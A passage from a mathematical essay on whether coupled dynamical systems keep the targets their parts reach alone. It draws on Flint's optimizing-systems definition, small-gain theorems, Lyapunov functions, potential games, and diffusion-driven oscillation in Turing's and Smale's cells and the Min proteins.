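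Looser joint targets have larger basins. The condition "at least one of the two is at 1" has a basin of 99 percent, since it fails only when both copies start at or below 0.1. For ten copies, "at least eight are at 1" has a basin of about 93 percent. These conditions are also attractors of the joint system, if the remaining coordinates can be anywhere in the interval. The robustness of a collection of parts therefore depends on how many of them have to reach their targets.

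*Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) describes *basin stability*, a measure used in research on networks that relates the volume of a basin to the likelihood of returning after a random perturbation. Another version covers perturbations of a single node, and the two give very different figures for the ten copies. If all ten are at 1 and a random shock hits one of them, the joint system recovers 90 percent of the time. If independent shocks hit all ten at once, it recovers 35 percent of the time. If one common cause sends all ten to the same random state, it recovers 90 percent of the time, because the copies either all recover or all fail to. For parts that do not interact, multiplying the fractions is therefore correct only when the shocks are also independent.

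A different way to compare optimizing systems is by how much they narrow down the possibilities. A natural score is

log₂(size of basin / size of target),

which counts how many times the system halves the range of states it might be in. Suppose that a coarse description of a growing tree has 1,024 starting states, all of which lead to one final state. The score is 10 bits. If a thermostat brings a room to a single reading from any of 64 readings, it scores 6 bits. The two together have 1,024 × 64 = 65,536 joint starting states and one final state, for a score of 16 bits. Scores add because both basin sizes and target sizes multiply.

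This holds only for the target in which both parts have arrived. The target "at least one has arrived" contains 1,087 of the 65,536 joint states. If all 65,536 states are in its basin, the score is about 5.9 bits, slightly less than the thermostat's score alone.

The score and the basin fraction can also move in opposite directions. If the interval in the example above is divided into 1,000 equal levels, about 900 of them lead to one, and each part scores 9.8 bits. Ten parts together score 98 bits, but their basin shrinks to 35 percent of the joint state space. The collection is therefore a far stronger optimizer than any of its members when judged by the score, but much less dependable when judged by the basin fraction.

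### When scores fail to add

An older measure shows how much we assume when we add scores. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) ranks outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one achieved, divides that count by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes log₂ of the inverse of the fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

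If two independent parts both do this, there are 64 joint outcomes. The joint score depends on how one ranks them, and the rankings for the parts do not determine that. If "at least as good" means at least as good in both parts, then four outcomes qualify, and the joint score is 4 bits, the sum of the parts' scores. If one instead ranks outcomes by the total of the two ranks, a first place and a third place are as good as two second places. Then six outcomes qualify, and the score falls to about 3.4 bits.

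The measure also needs a baseline, because, as Dovetail points out, measuring changes of state in bits requires a probability measure on the state space. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which represents what would happen without the optimizing action. Two parts that do not interact can still have correlated defaults. For example, two identical rooms on the same street might always have the same temperature without heating, with each of 64 readings equally likely. Bringing one room to the best reading scores 6 bits. Bringing both there also scores 6 bits rather than 12, because by default the second room would be at that reading whenever the first was.

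A reader's comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a quantity that captures this discrepancy. For a given joint outcome, it compares the default probability of doing at least as well in both parts with the product of the separate probabilities:

log₂ [ P(both) / (P(first) × P(second)) ].

The full proposal averages this over outcomes. For the two rooms at the best reading, the value is log₂[(1/64)/(1/4,096)] = 6 bits, which is the amount by which the sum exceeds the joint score. The value is zero when the defaults are independent. Another commenter objected that choosing the right default distribution is basically the whole problem. That objection applies here too, because whether two systems together achieve 6 bits or 12 depends on what we assume would have happened without them, even if they do not interact.

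### A tree in Peru and a thermostat in Oslo

One of the main examples in Flint's essay is a tree in a sealed region of soil and air. The tree grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it keeps growing if someone cuts off a branch. If this tree is in Peru and a heated room with a thermostat is in Oslo, and each has the power it needs, we can treat the two as one system. The joint target is a full-grown tree and a room at its set temperature. The joint basin contains every combination of a viable tree and a working heater. The pair satisfies the definition of an optimizing system because it moves toward the target from anywhere in this basin and recovers if someone breaks a branch in Peru or opens a window in Oslo.

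None of Flint's three scales for grading optimizing systems counts against the pair. If one counts the dimensions along which a system can absorb a disturbance, the pair is more robust than either part, because the dimensions add up. It is as retargetable as the thermostat, because a tiny change to the stored temperature gives the pair a new target set. Duality concerns the split between engine and object, so it does not cover a split into two unrelated systems. By the bit count above, the pair is a better optimizer than the tree or the thermostat alone.

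This result is arguably harmless, since two objects miles apart also have a combined mass and nobody concludes that they form a machine. Flint holds that people discover optimizing systems rather than design them, and that the world's configuration space contains countless basins, so an odd basin spanning Peru and Oslo is not very surprising. But Flint also says basins matter because someone can put the world into one and then leave it alone. The joint basin doesn't save work in this way, because someone still has to plant the tree and install the thermostat. Every target of the pair is a combination of the parts' targets, which suggests one way to look for separate optimizing systems inside a larger one.

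The definition therefore makes it easy for a collection to be an optimizing system. A forest growing back after a storm is not by itself evidence that its trees help one another, because the same number of trees in sealed boxes would grow back too.

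## Coupled systems that keep their parts' targets

Trees in a real forest shade one another and draw on the same water, so each tree's height depends on its neighbours. When two parts influence each other like this, each part's state is the other's input, and the inputs keep changing until both parts stop. To show that the parts still reach their targets, one has to find the joint states in which the pair can rest and then show that the pair moves toward them, which is harder.

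### Where a coupled pair can rest

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* proves that a whole is at equilibrium if and only if each part is at equilibrium in the conditions that the other parts provide. Suppose that the joint state (x, y) is at rest, so neither x nor y is changing. Since y determines x's input, that input is constant, and x is at rest under it. The same holds for y. Conversely, if each part is in a state that is at rest under the input it gets from the other, neither part changes, so the whole is at rest.

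For example, suppose two rooms like the one described earlier are side by side on a 10 °C day, with their dials at 20 and 22 °C. Alone, they would settle at 18 and 19.6 °C. If heat also passes through the wall between them, moving each room a tenth of the way toward its neighbour's temperature at each step, the pair can rest at about 18.2 and 19.4 °C. At each step the cooler room then loses 0.82 degrees to the outside and gains 0.71 from its heater and 0.11 through the wall, so its temperature stays constant. The warmer room's gains and losses balance in the same way.

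If both dials were at 20, both rooms would rest at 18 degrees, as they would alone, because no heat flows between equally warm rooms. In general, a pair of targets is still a resting state of the coupled system if each part, when at its target, gives the other an input under which the other stays at its own target.

Ashby also describes the theorem as a power of veto. Suppose two machines, A and B, move in steps, and B's state makes A's present state a resting one. A stays put for that step. But if B is not at rest, its state changes, which changes A's input, and A will probably start moving again. Ashby describes this as A proposing an equilibrium and B refusing it. The whole can rest only in a state that no part vetoes, a principle Ashby also used to explain the homeostat, a self-adjusting machine.

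An exercise in the book asks whether the reader can couple three machines so that the whole rests at (0, 0, 0):

next x = −x + α,  next y = 2βy + 3,  next z = −γz + δ.

The Greek letters are inputs, which can be connected to the machines' states in any way. At the proposed state, x stays at 0 if α is 0, and z stays at 0 if δ is 0. But when y is 0, its next value is 3 whatever β is, so the system cannot rest at the proposed state under any wiring. y can rest at other values. If β is −1, for instance, y stays at 1, but it does not return there after a disturbance. A y of 1.1 goes to 0.8, then to 1.4 and then to 0.2, and its distance from 1 doubles at every step.

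### Calculating the resting states

Ashby's theorem tests one joint state at a time. Spivak turns the same idea into a calculation that finds all the resting states at once. Each open system gets a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output. The entry in a given row and column is the number of states that rest under that input and produce that output. Joining systems then corresponds to standard operations on their matrices:

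- If one system's output is the next one's input, multiply the matrices.
- If the systems run in parallel, with separate inputs and outputs, take the *Kronecker product*, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.
- If an output feeds back into an input, take the *partial trace*, which keeps only the entries where the two signals match and adds them up over the possible signals.

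Matrix multiplication counts the resting states of two systems in series. For each signal b that could pass between them, multiply the number of ways the first system can rest with input a and output b by the number of ways the second can rest with input b and output c. The sum of these products over all b is the number of resting states with input a and output c, which is also how matrix multiplication computes the entry for a and c.

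Two tiny machines show the method at work. Each has the states 0 and 1, and its output is its state. At every step, a *copier* takes on the value of its input, and an *inverter* takes on the opposite value. Their matrices, side by side, are:

| Input | Copier, output 0 | Copier, output 1 | Inverter, output 0 | Inverter, output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

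If the copier feeds the inverter, the product of their matrices is the inverter's matrix, so at rest the chain turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the end of the chain is connected back to its start, the output must equal the input, so only the diagonal entries matter. These add up to 0, so a copier and an inverter in a loop can never rest. For two copiers in a loop, the diagonal adds up to 2, since both can be at 0 or both at 1. Two inverters in a loop also have two resting states, with the machines in opposite states. A copier and an inverter in parallel, with separate inputs, have a four-by-four matrix and one resting state for each of the four pairs of inputs.

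The method saves more work as the number of parts grows. Spivak's longest example, a chain of eight machines with feedback, has 5,832 joint states. Multiplying small matrices and taking a partial trace shows that 16 of these states are steady under one input and 2 under the other. If the matrix entries are lists of states instead of counts, the same operations identify the steady states.

Neither Ashby's theorem nor Spivak's matrices show that a resting state attracts other states. A copier by itself is an ideal optimizing system, since it reaches its target from either state in one step under a constant input. But if two copiers in a loop start in opposite states, they swap values forever, alternating between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so half of the joint states never lead to rest.

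Spivak gives an example of the reverse, in which feedback makes an unstable part stable. Suppose that a system with inputs a and b obeys

x′ = 2x − 3b + a

and has x as its output. Under constant inputs it has a resting state at (3b − a)/2, but x moves away from it. If the output is connected to the input b, the equation becomes x′ = −x + a, and x settles at a from anywhere.

To predict this from the part alone, Spivak adds three derivatives to each resting state: how the velocity responds to the state, how the velocity responds to the input, and how the output responds to the state. In the example they are 2, −3 (for the input b) and 1. Feeding the output back gives a new response of 2 + (−3)(1) = −1, which is negative, so small disturbances die out. This calculation works for any wiring, but it describes only the motion very close to a resting state and doesn't give the size of the basin.

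### Weak coupling

One way to guarantee attraction is to keep the parts' influence on each other small. If one part has an attractor with attracting neighbourhood U, and the other has one with attracting neighbourhood V, then U × V is an attracting neighbourhood for the uncoupled pair. It remains attracting under weak enough coupling, so the coupled pair has an attractor inside U × V. If U and V fit closely around the parts' targets and the pair starts in U × V, each part ends up near its own target.

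To see how weak the coupling must be, take two copies of the system with targets at 1 and −1, and let each pull the other toward itself with strength ε:

x′ = x − x³ + ε(y − x),  y′ = y − y³ + ε(x − y).

When both parts are at 1 or both are at −1, the pull is zero, so these joint targets stay where they were. The case with x near 1 and y near −1 is harder, and the argument uses the region where x is between ½ and 1 and y is between −1 and −½. At the inner edge, x = ½, x alone would rise at a rate of 0.375. The pull from y reduces this rate by at most 1.5ε, so x cannot leave through this edge if ε is below ¼. At x = 1, the pull points inward. The same reasoning applies to y.

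So the pair still has a target in this region for every ε below ¼. When ε = 0.1, the target is at about (0.89, −0.89), so each part has moved about a tenth of the way toward the centre. The bound of ¼ is lower than necessary, because the exact solution shows that this target persists until ε reaches ⅓.

The argument shows that the target survives coupling, but not that every state in its basin still leads to it. Suppose the pair starts at (0.9, −0.05). Without coupling, it goes to (1, −1). With ε = 0.1, x pulls y upward at a rate of 0.095, while y's own motion lowers it at only about 0.05. So y rises and the pair ends at (1, 1), even though every target still exists.

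### The small-gain condition

The coupling need not be very weak if disturbances shrink as they pass around the loop between the parts. The simplest case is

x′ = −x + ay,  y′ = −y + ax.

Without coupling, each part goes to 0, and (0, 0) remains a resting state for every a. Adding and subtracting the equations gives

(x + y)′ = −(1 − a)(x + y),  (x − y)′ = −(1 + a)(x − y).

The parts keep their targets exactly when |a| < 1, because only then do the sum and the difference both shrink to zero. At a = 1 the sum never changes, and a pair that starts at (1, 0) ends at (½, ½). At a = 2 the sum grows without limit. Convergence slows as a approaches 1. With a = 0.9, the sum shrinks a tenth as fast as either part would alone. This slowdown matters if the definition requires convergence within a finite time.

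The number |a| is the *gain* of each part. If someone holds y at a constant value c, x settles at ac, so the part multiplies its input by a. A disturbance that travels from x to y and back to x returns multiplied by a². The *small-gain condition* requires the product of the gains around the loop to be less than 1. In the two adjoining rooms, warming one room by one degree raises the other's resting temperature by a sixth of a degree. The product of the gains is 1/36, well below 1, so the rooms satisfy the condition.

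Ashby had warned against judging a loop only by whether its feedback is positive or negative. Consider the rule

next x = ½y,  next y = ½x.

Raising either variable raises the other, but the pair still converges to (0, 0). For example, (10, 10) goes to (5, 5). The positive feedback does not create a vicious circle because the loop gain is only ¼.

The small-gain condition has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the size of the feedback, not its sign. If the two couplings have different strengths a and b, so that x′ = −x + ay and y′ = −y + bx, the pair converges whenever ab < 1. With a = 10 and b = −10, the loop gain is 100, but the pair still spirals in to (0, 0), because a rise in x makes y fall, which brings x back down. The condition is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. It was also necessary in the earlier case, where both couplings had strength a, because a²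 cannot be negative.

For nonlinear systems, a single number may not describe how strongly a part responds to its input. Eduardo Sontag's notion of *input-to-state stability*, from 1989, uses a function instead. One way to write it is

|x(t)| ≤ max{ β(|x(0)|, t), γ(the largest |input| so far) }.

The term β describes the effect of the starting state and fades to zero with time. The gain function γ is zero when the input is zero, increases with the size of the input, and limits how far the input can push the state.

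In 1994 Zhong-Ping Jiang, Andrew Teel and Laurent Praly proved a small-gain theorem for such systems. Two of them in a loop converge to zero from every starting state if

γ₁(γ₂(s)) < s for every s > 0.

Their version adds the two terms instead of taking the larger, so it needs a safety margin. The main idea is to bound X and Y, the largest sizes that x and y keep returning to in the long run. Since each part's input is the other part's state, X ≤ γ₁(Y) and Y ≤ γ₂(X), so X ≤ γ₁(γ₂(X)). But γ₁(γ₂(X)) is less than X whenever X is positive, so X must be 0. The full proof must also show that x and y don't grow without bound, since X and Y would not exist if they did.

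The following pair needs gain functions:

x′ = −x³ + y,  y′ = −y + kx³,  with k > 0.

If y stays at s, x settles at the cube root of s. The ratio of this response to the input grows without bound as s approaches zero, so this part has no finite gain. The other part turns an input of s into ks³. Around the loop, the first part turns s³ into s and the second turns s into ks³. Each pass therefore multiplies by k, and the pair converges to (0, 0) exactly when k < 1.

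Bin and Angeli (2025), in *On an Abstraction of Lyapunov and Lagrange Stability*, prove a small-gain theorem that needs no numerical gains. The theorem uses a set B of acceptable behaviours for a pair of coupled systems and a set A of external conditions, such as starting states and outside inputs. If every behaviour outside B comes out inside B after enough passes around the loop under conditions in A, then the joined system's behaviour under those conditions always lies in B. This holds because an actual behaviour of the closed loop reproduces itself on each pass, so one that began outside B would stay outside, contradicting the assumption.

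They apply the theorem to staying close to a target, within bounds and safe. None of these properties implies that the system returns to a target, so the result is more general than Jiang, Teel and Praly's but supports a weaker conclusion.

Bin and Angeli also show that keeping each part close to its own target set may not keep the pair close to a joint target set. Two devices receive the same number d. One outputs d, and the other outputs d if it is between 0 and 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. The outputs are equal while d is between 0 and 1, but if d rises to 1.01, they become 1.01 and 0. Each is still within 0.01 of the range from 0 to 1, but they are no longer close to each other. A joint target that consists of a relation between the parts therefore needs its own proof of stability.

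### A shared objective

Even strongly coupled parts settle if every move improves the same quantity and the quantity cannot improve forever. Suppose that each part moves downhill on a common function V(x, y):

x′ = −∂V/∂x,  y′ = −∂V/∂y.

Then V changes at the rate −(x′² + y′²), so it falls whenever either part is moving. The pair cannot cycle, because V would have to rise for it to return to an earlier state.

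The linear pair from the small-gain example has such a function, V = ½x² + ½y² − axy. For |a| < 1, V has its minimum at (0, 0). For a > 1, V decreases without bound along the line x = y, and the pair diverges even though both parts continually improve V. The objective must therefore have a minimum, and the parts keep their original targets only if the minimum is at those targets.

Game theory has a version in which the parts have different objectives. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the term *potential game* for it in 1996. Each player has their own payoff, and a single function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes their action. If players take turns and move only when it improves their own payoff, the potential rises with every move. With finitely many players and actions, the moves must eventually stop, at a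 point where no player can do better by moving alone.

For instance, three drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes for each driver on it, and road B always takes 25. If all three take road A, each needs 30 minutes, and one can save 5 by switching to B. The other two then need 20 minutes each, and no driver can save time by switching. If drivers switch one at a time whenever it saves them time, they end up with two on A and one on B from any of the eight possible arrangements. The three drivers are therefore an optimizing system with a target set of three arrangements. If someone moves a driver to the other road, the two-to-one split returns, though perhaps with a different driver on B.

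Here the potential, which the drivers' moves reduce, is the sum of 10 for the first driver on road A, 20 for the second and 30 for the third, plus 25 for each driver on road B. The switch from A to B lowers this sum from 60 to 55, matching the 5 minutes that the driver saved. The sum is neither any one driver's travel time nor the total, which is 65 minutes after the switch and would be only 60 with one driver on A and two on B. Each driver ends up on the best road given what the others do, but none gets the 10-minute trip they would have had alone.

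The requirement to take turns matters because the two copiers in a loop can swap values forever if both update at once. The copiers act like players rewarded for matching each other, and the potential is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. If the first copier updates alone, (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), and the pair stays there. In continuous time, parts that move downhill on V can move simultaneously, because each changes only infinitesimally before responding to the other.

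### Lyapunov functions

A common objective is a special case of a tool that Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892 for proving stability without solving the equations of motion. A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at a resting state and positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves:

V(x*) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for x ≠ x*,  V′ ≤ 0,

where x* is the resting state and V′ is the rate at which V changes along the motion. If such a function exists, the resting state is *stable*, which means that a system that starts close enough to it stays close. For a pendulum without friction, the energy is a Lyapunov function. The pendulum stays near the bottom if it starts there with little energy, but it swings forever. To show that a system actually converges, V must keep falling until the system reaches the target. A region bounded by a level of V is then an attracting neighbourhood, as long as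 the region is bounded and lies within the part of the state space where V falls.

For two parts that do not interact, the sum of their Lyapunov functions is a Lyapunov function for the pair, because neither term ever increases. Coupling adds cross terms that can spoil this. In the linear pair, the sum V = ½x² + ½y² changes at the rate

V′ = −x² − y² + 2axy,

which is at most −(1 − |a|)(x² + y²). This is negative away from (0, 0) when |a| < 1, so the sum still works. For the pair with cubes, one has to weight the parts correctly. The function V = ¼kx⁴ + ½y² changes at the rate

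V′ = −(y − kx³)² − k(1 − k)x⁶,

which is negative away from (0, 0) when k is between 0 and 1. The separate parts give no hint that x needs the weight k, which comes from the strength of the coupling.

Two papers from 2025 restate Lyapunov's theory in category theory, which studies structures through the maps between them. In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) treat a Lyapunov function V as a map from the system to the simplest stable system, whose state is a non-negative number that never changes. The map need not match the two motions exactly, since V may fall while the number stays fixed. They set out what a mathematical setting must contain for this to work, and prove that a Lyapunov function guarantees stability in any such setting. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* starts from a system's completed motion, whereas *Categorical Lyapunov Stability II* (Ames,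 Mattenet and Moeller, 2025) starts from the law of motion, which is usually what is known.

The second paper's operation for combining systems produces only independent pairs. It is mainly used to run a clock beside a system that stands still, which helps define what counts as a solution. The paper has no theorem about whether a pair is stable once its parts are coupled.

Ames, Mattenet and Moeller also prove a converse, that under further assumptions every stable resting state has a Lyapunov function. The function assigns to each starting state the greatest distance from the resting state that the system will reach. A suitable V therefore exists for any stable coupled pair that meets those assumptions. But computing it requires already knowing how the pair moves, and the theorem doesn't show how to build it from the Lyapunov functions of the parts.

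## Coupled systems that lose a target or gain a new one

Without such a guarantee, we can conclude little about the pair from how each part behaves alone. As the linear pair x′ = −x + 2y, y′ = −y + 2x showed, two parts that settle alone can grow without limit together. Other failures are easier to miss, because the target survives but attracts fewer states, or because the coupling seems only to even out differences. Coupling can also bring a part to rest at a state it would otherwise leave.

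### A target that keeps only part of its basin

Consider the driven pair

x′ = −x + x²y,  y′ = −y.

If y stays at 0, x obeys x′ = −x and goes to 0 from any starting value. Whatever x does, y also goes to 0 from any starting value. The influence of y on x fades as y shrinks, but this does not guarantee that x goes to 0. It does when the system starts at (x, y) = (1, 1), but from (2, 2) x becomes infinite at about time 0.35.

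Substituting u = 1/x makes the pair easy to solve. The new variable obeys u′ = −x′/x² = u − y, and y at time t is y₀e⁻ᵗ, so

u(t) = (1/x₀ − y₀/2)eᵗ + (y₀/2)e⁻ᵗ,

where x₀ and y₀ are the starting values. x goes to 0 if u grows without limit, and x becomes infinite if u reaches 0. Suppose that both starting values are positive. If x₀y₀ < 2, the first coefficient is positive, u grows, and the pair reaches the origin. If x₀y₀ > 2, that coefficient is negative, and u falls to 0 at time ½ ln[x₀y₀/(x₀y₀ − 2)]. If the product is exactly 2, only the second term remains, and x grows like eᵗ. Two negative starting values give the mirror image of this, and values with opposite signs always lead to the origin. The basin is therefore the set of states with x₀y₀ < 2.

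The number 2 also appears in the equation for the product p = xy, which is p′ = p(p − 2). The product therefore moves toward 0 from any value below 2 and grows from any value above 2.

How much of the basin is lost this way depends on the range of starting states. If x and y both start between −2 and 2, about 92 percent of the joint states lead to the origin. If they start between −10 and 10, only about 55 percent do. For independent parts with full basins, multiplying the basin fractions would give 100 percent in both cases.

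Testing the parts one at a time would not reveal the problem. If the pair is at the origin and someone pushes only x or only y, the product is still 0, so the pair recovers no matter how large the push is. Only pushing both can move the pair out of the basin.

Making y settle faster enlarges the basin but does not restore all of it. If y′ = −ky, the same calculation gives the condition x₀y₀ < 1 + k. With k = 9, the pair reaches its target from any starting state with x₀y₀ < 10.

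In a driven pair, the joint target always attracts some region around itself if y's target attracts nearby states and x's target does too while y is at its own target. Near the origin, x²y is tiny compared with x, so the pair behaves almost like two independent parts there. The joint target can stop attracting altogether only if each part influences the other.

### Diffusion that increases a difference

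In 1952 Alan Turing asked how diffusion between biological cells could produce patterns. Rajapakse and Smale (2016), in *Emergence of function*, discuss Turing's example of two identical cells. Each contains two substances, with concentrations x and y, which react according to

x′ = 5x − 6y + 1,  y′ = 6x − 7y + 1.

A cell by itself settles at (1, 1). Now put a membrane between two such cells. Each substance flows from the cell with more of it to the cell with less, at 0.5 times the difference for x and 4.5 times the difference for y. Diffusion alone would make the cells equal. But if d and e are the differences between the cells in x and in y, then

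d′ = 4d − 6e,  e′ = 6d − 16e.

If d = 3 and e = 1, these equations give d′ = 6 and e′ = 2, so both differences grow in proportion to exp(2t). The averages of the two cells still go to 1.

This happens because x promotes both itself and y, while y suppresses x. In an isolated cell, a surplus of x produces extra y, which brings x back down. In the coupled cells, most of the extra y diffuses through the membrane into the other cell and suppresses x there instead. The first cell's surplus of x therefore grows, and so does the other cell's shortage.

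Turing's equations are linear, so the differences grow until some concentration reaches zero. Linear systems cannot have oscillations that survive small changes to their equations (Barkmeijer, 1987, *Periodic attractors as a result of diffusion*), so in the 1970s the mathematician Stephen Smale looked for nonlinear cells that would oscillate forever when joined.

### Smale's cells

Smale's cell contains four chemicals, and its state x is the list of their concentrations. A reaction law R governs each cell, and a matrix M gives each chemical its own rate of exchange through the membrane:

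x₁′ = R(x₁) + M(x₂ − x₁),  x₂′ = R(x₂) + M(x₁ − x₂).

Smale chose R so that an isolated cell reaches the same resting state from every starting state. He called such cells "mathematically dead" (quoted in Mustafin, 2014, *Awakened oscillations in coupled consumer-resource pairs*). The joined cells oscillate forever if the exchange rates are suitable. Their joint state has eight coordinates, and Barkmeijer reports that almost every starting state leads to the same closed loop.

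A smaller example is easier to check. Stankovski, Pereira and colleagues (2017), in *Coupling functions*, describe cells with three variables, a, b and c, measured from their resting levels:

a′ = (a − b + c)s,  b′ = as,  c′ = (−4a + 2b − 3c)s,

where s = 1 + a² + b² + c². Without the factor s, this is a linear system that goes to zero from everywhere. The factor is always positive, so it changes only the speed along each path, and an isolated cell goes to zero too.

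Stankovski and colleagues report that two such cells oscillate when the coupling strength ε exceeds 0.6512. They describe the coupling as an equal exchange of all three variables, but that would only make small differences between the cells die out faster. Their figure fits an exchange of c alone. Near the resting state, the difference between the cells then obeys the linear law with −3 − 2ε in place of −3. Its growth rates λ are the roots of

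λ³ + (2 + 2ε)λ² + (2 − 2ε)λ + (1 + 2ε) = 0.

Small differences die out as long as (2 + 2ε)(2 − 2ε) > 1 + 2ε, by the standard stability test for cubic equations. This holds for ε below (√13 − 1)/4, or about 0.651. At the threshold, a small difference oscillates with a period of 7.5 time units, without growing or shrinking.

Above the threshold, the state with both cells at zero is still the pair's only resting state, but it is no longer an attractor. The joint state stays bounded because, far from zero, the factor s makes the reactions much stronger than the exchange. From almost every starting state, the pair therefore keeps moving forever.

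*Two mutually loss-coupled lasers featuring astable multivibrator* (2014) mentions that Smale thought it would be harder to make resting systems oscillate through diffusive coupling with only two or three chemicals. Stankovski and colleagues credit the first examples with three chemicals to Alexander Pogromsky and two co-workers, and report that three is the minimum under suitable conditions. In *On diffusion driven oscillations in coupled dynamical systems*, Pogromsky, Glad and Nijmeijer describe how the systems in those examples switch directly from rest to oscillation once diffusion passes a threshold.

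Two chemicals are enough if the oscillation arises less directly. In Barkmeijer's example, only one of them passes through the membrane at first. When its exchange rate exceeds 0.05, the original resting state becomes unstable and two new ones appear, in which the cells differ. Above about 0.8, the new states become unstable too, and no resting state attracts the pair of cells. Barkmeijer proved that the pair stays within bounds for suitable exchange rates, and found closed loops numerically.

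### When diffusion is harmless

Nijholt, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Chaotic behavior in diffusively coupled systems*, study networks of identical parts that exchange all their variables. Weak coupling leaves the common resting state stable, and strong coupling typically does too. Coupling of intermediate strength can make it unstable, but only if an isolated part, after some small disturbances, moves further from its target before returning.

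Turing's cell has this property. Raising x by 2 and y by 1 from the resting state makes both grow further at first, at rates of 4 and 5. In the three-variable cell, raising the variable a alone has a similar effect.

If the parts never move away from their target, diffusion cannot dislodge them. Rajapakse and Smale prove this for identical cells whose distance from the resting state always decreases, provided that their basin is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For two cells at x₁ and x₂, measured from the resting state, the sum of the squared distances changes at the rate

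2x₁·R(x₁) + 2x₂·R(x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂)·M(x₁ − x₂),

where the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The first two terms are negative away from the resting state because each cell approaches it, and diffusion makes the third negative or zero. The sum is therefore a Lyapunov function for the pair. This also explains why cells with a single chemical cannot oscillate in this way. On a line, a state that goes to 0 from everywhere has no way to get there except by moving closer all the time.

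The theorem depends on how one measures distance. Like every stable linear system, Turing's cell approaches its target steadily by some other measure, but diffusion can push the joint state away from the target by that measure. The parts and the coupling must both reduce the same quantity, which one cannot check by looking at the parts alone.

Coupling can also create chaos, which is bounded motion that never repeats and depends very sensitively on the starting state. Nijholt and colleagues show this for parts with at least four variables in networks that are not too symmetric, such as a star with one central part connected to all the others.

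### The Min proteins

A real cell partly parallels Smale's example. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the proteins MinD and MinE oscillate between the two ends of the cell, which lets the bacterium position its division machinery in the middle. *Diffusive coupling of two well-mixed compartments elucidates elementary principles* (Brauns, Halatek and Frey, 2020) models the cell as two compartments that exchange proteins by diffusion. In this model, an isolated compartment has only stable resting states, but two joined compartments oscillate.

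MinD on the membrane recruits more MinD, so the protein collects in one half of the cell. MinD also recruits MinE, which makes MinD detach from the membrane. As MinE accumulates in that half, MinD switches to the other half, and the process repeats. If MinE moved equally fast on the membrane and in the interior of the cell, it would spread evenly and the switching would stop. The model predicts that MinD would then stay at one end or the other, so coupling would create two new resting targets and no loop.

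Brauns and colleagues note the parallel with Smale's cells. However, Smale's cell has one resting state, whereas the resting state of a Min compartment depends on how much of each protein it contains. In the model, the reactions never change these amounts, but diffusion does, so the state toward which each compartment moves keeps changing.

Mustafin's model shows that new oscillations don't require diffusion. Two species each live on their own food supply. In isolation, each species and its food settle at steady levels from any start where the species is present. If the species interfere mildly with each other and their numbers change much faster than the food supplies, they take turns dominating. If the interference is strong, one species dominates permanently.

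### Whether the oscillating pair is optimizing

Each of Smale's cells is an optimizing system on its own, but the coupled pair is one only if loops count as targets, not only states of rest. The loop is then the pair's new target. It is a curve in an eight-dimensional space, and almost every starting state leads to it. The pair returns to the loop after small disturbances, though a disturbance can leave it permanently ahead of or behind its earlier schedule.

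For the Min proteins, it seems more natural to count the loop as a target. The bacterium finds its middle because the proteins keep moving from end to end, so coming to rest at one end would be a failure. But this argument relies on biological function, which isn't part of Flint's definition.

Even if loops count as targets, neither of Smale's coupled cells reaches the target it has when isolated. The state with both cells at those targets is still a resting state of the pair, and neither cell vetoes it in Ashby's sense, but it is unstable.

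### A part that would run away on its own

The failure also occurs in the other direction. Take

x′ = x − 4y,  y′ = 2x − 3y.

If y stays at 0, x obeys x′ = x and runs away from 0, doubling about every 0.7 units of time. Yet the pair converges to (0, 0) from every starting state. Its growth rates, the eigenvalues of the matrix of coefficients, are −1 ± 2i. The −1 makes disturbances shrink, and the 2i makes them oscillate as they do. From (1, 0), for example,

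x(t) = e⁻ᵗ(cos 2t + sin 2t),  y(t) = e⁻ᵗ sin 2t.

x first rises to about 1.08, falls through 0 at about time 1.2, swings to about −0.22 and then settles. With y stuck at 0, it would have reached about 3.2 by the time it first crosses 0 here.

An upright pole falls if left alone, but a controller can balance it by moving the base in response to its tilt. Together, the pole and controller form an optimizing system whose target is the upright position.

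The outcome depends on several features of the coupling:

- **Strength.** If −4y becomes −ky, the pair converges only for k > 1.5. The small-gain condition puts an upper limit on the coupling, but a runaway part needs a minimum amount.
- **Sign.** If the term is +4y, the controller pushes the wrong way, and the pair runs away from almost every start.
- **Speed.** If y responds s times as fast, so that y′ = s(2x − 3y), the pair converges only for s > ⅓. A slower controller would still settle at the right correction if x held still, but x has moved on by the time the correction arrives.

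Sometimes both parts leave the eventual joint target when isolated. Take two copies of the point that leaves the centre of a disc and settles into circling it at distance 1, with one circling faster than the other. Now let each pull the other toward itself with strength ε. If their rates of turning differ by Δ > 2, the derivation by Stankovski and colleagues shows that both come to rest at the centre when

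1 < ε < (4 + Δ²)/8.

For Δ = 4, the pull between the points draws both inward when its strength is between 1 and 2.5. This happens because the points circle at different rates, so each is often on the far side of the centre from the other. With a weaker pull they keep circling, and with a stronger one they circle at a common rate.

Stankovski and colleagues call this *oscillation death*, and it is the reverse of what happens to Smale's cells. If only states of rest count as targets, neither circling point is an optimizing system on its own, but the pair is. If loops also count, all three are optimizing systems, and coupling only replaces two circular targets with a single point.

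### Inferring the whole from the parts, and the parts from the whole

So far, a part "alone" has sometimes meant one with no connection to its neighbour and sometimes one whose neighbour stays fixed at its target. The two meanings are equivalent for the runaway pair but not for diffusion, where a part keeps losing or gaining material through the membrane even when its neighbour doesn't change.

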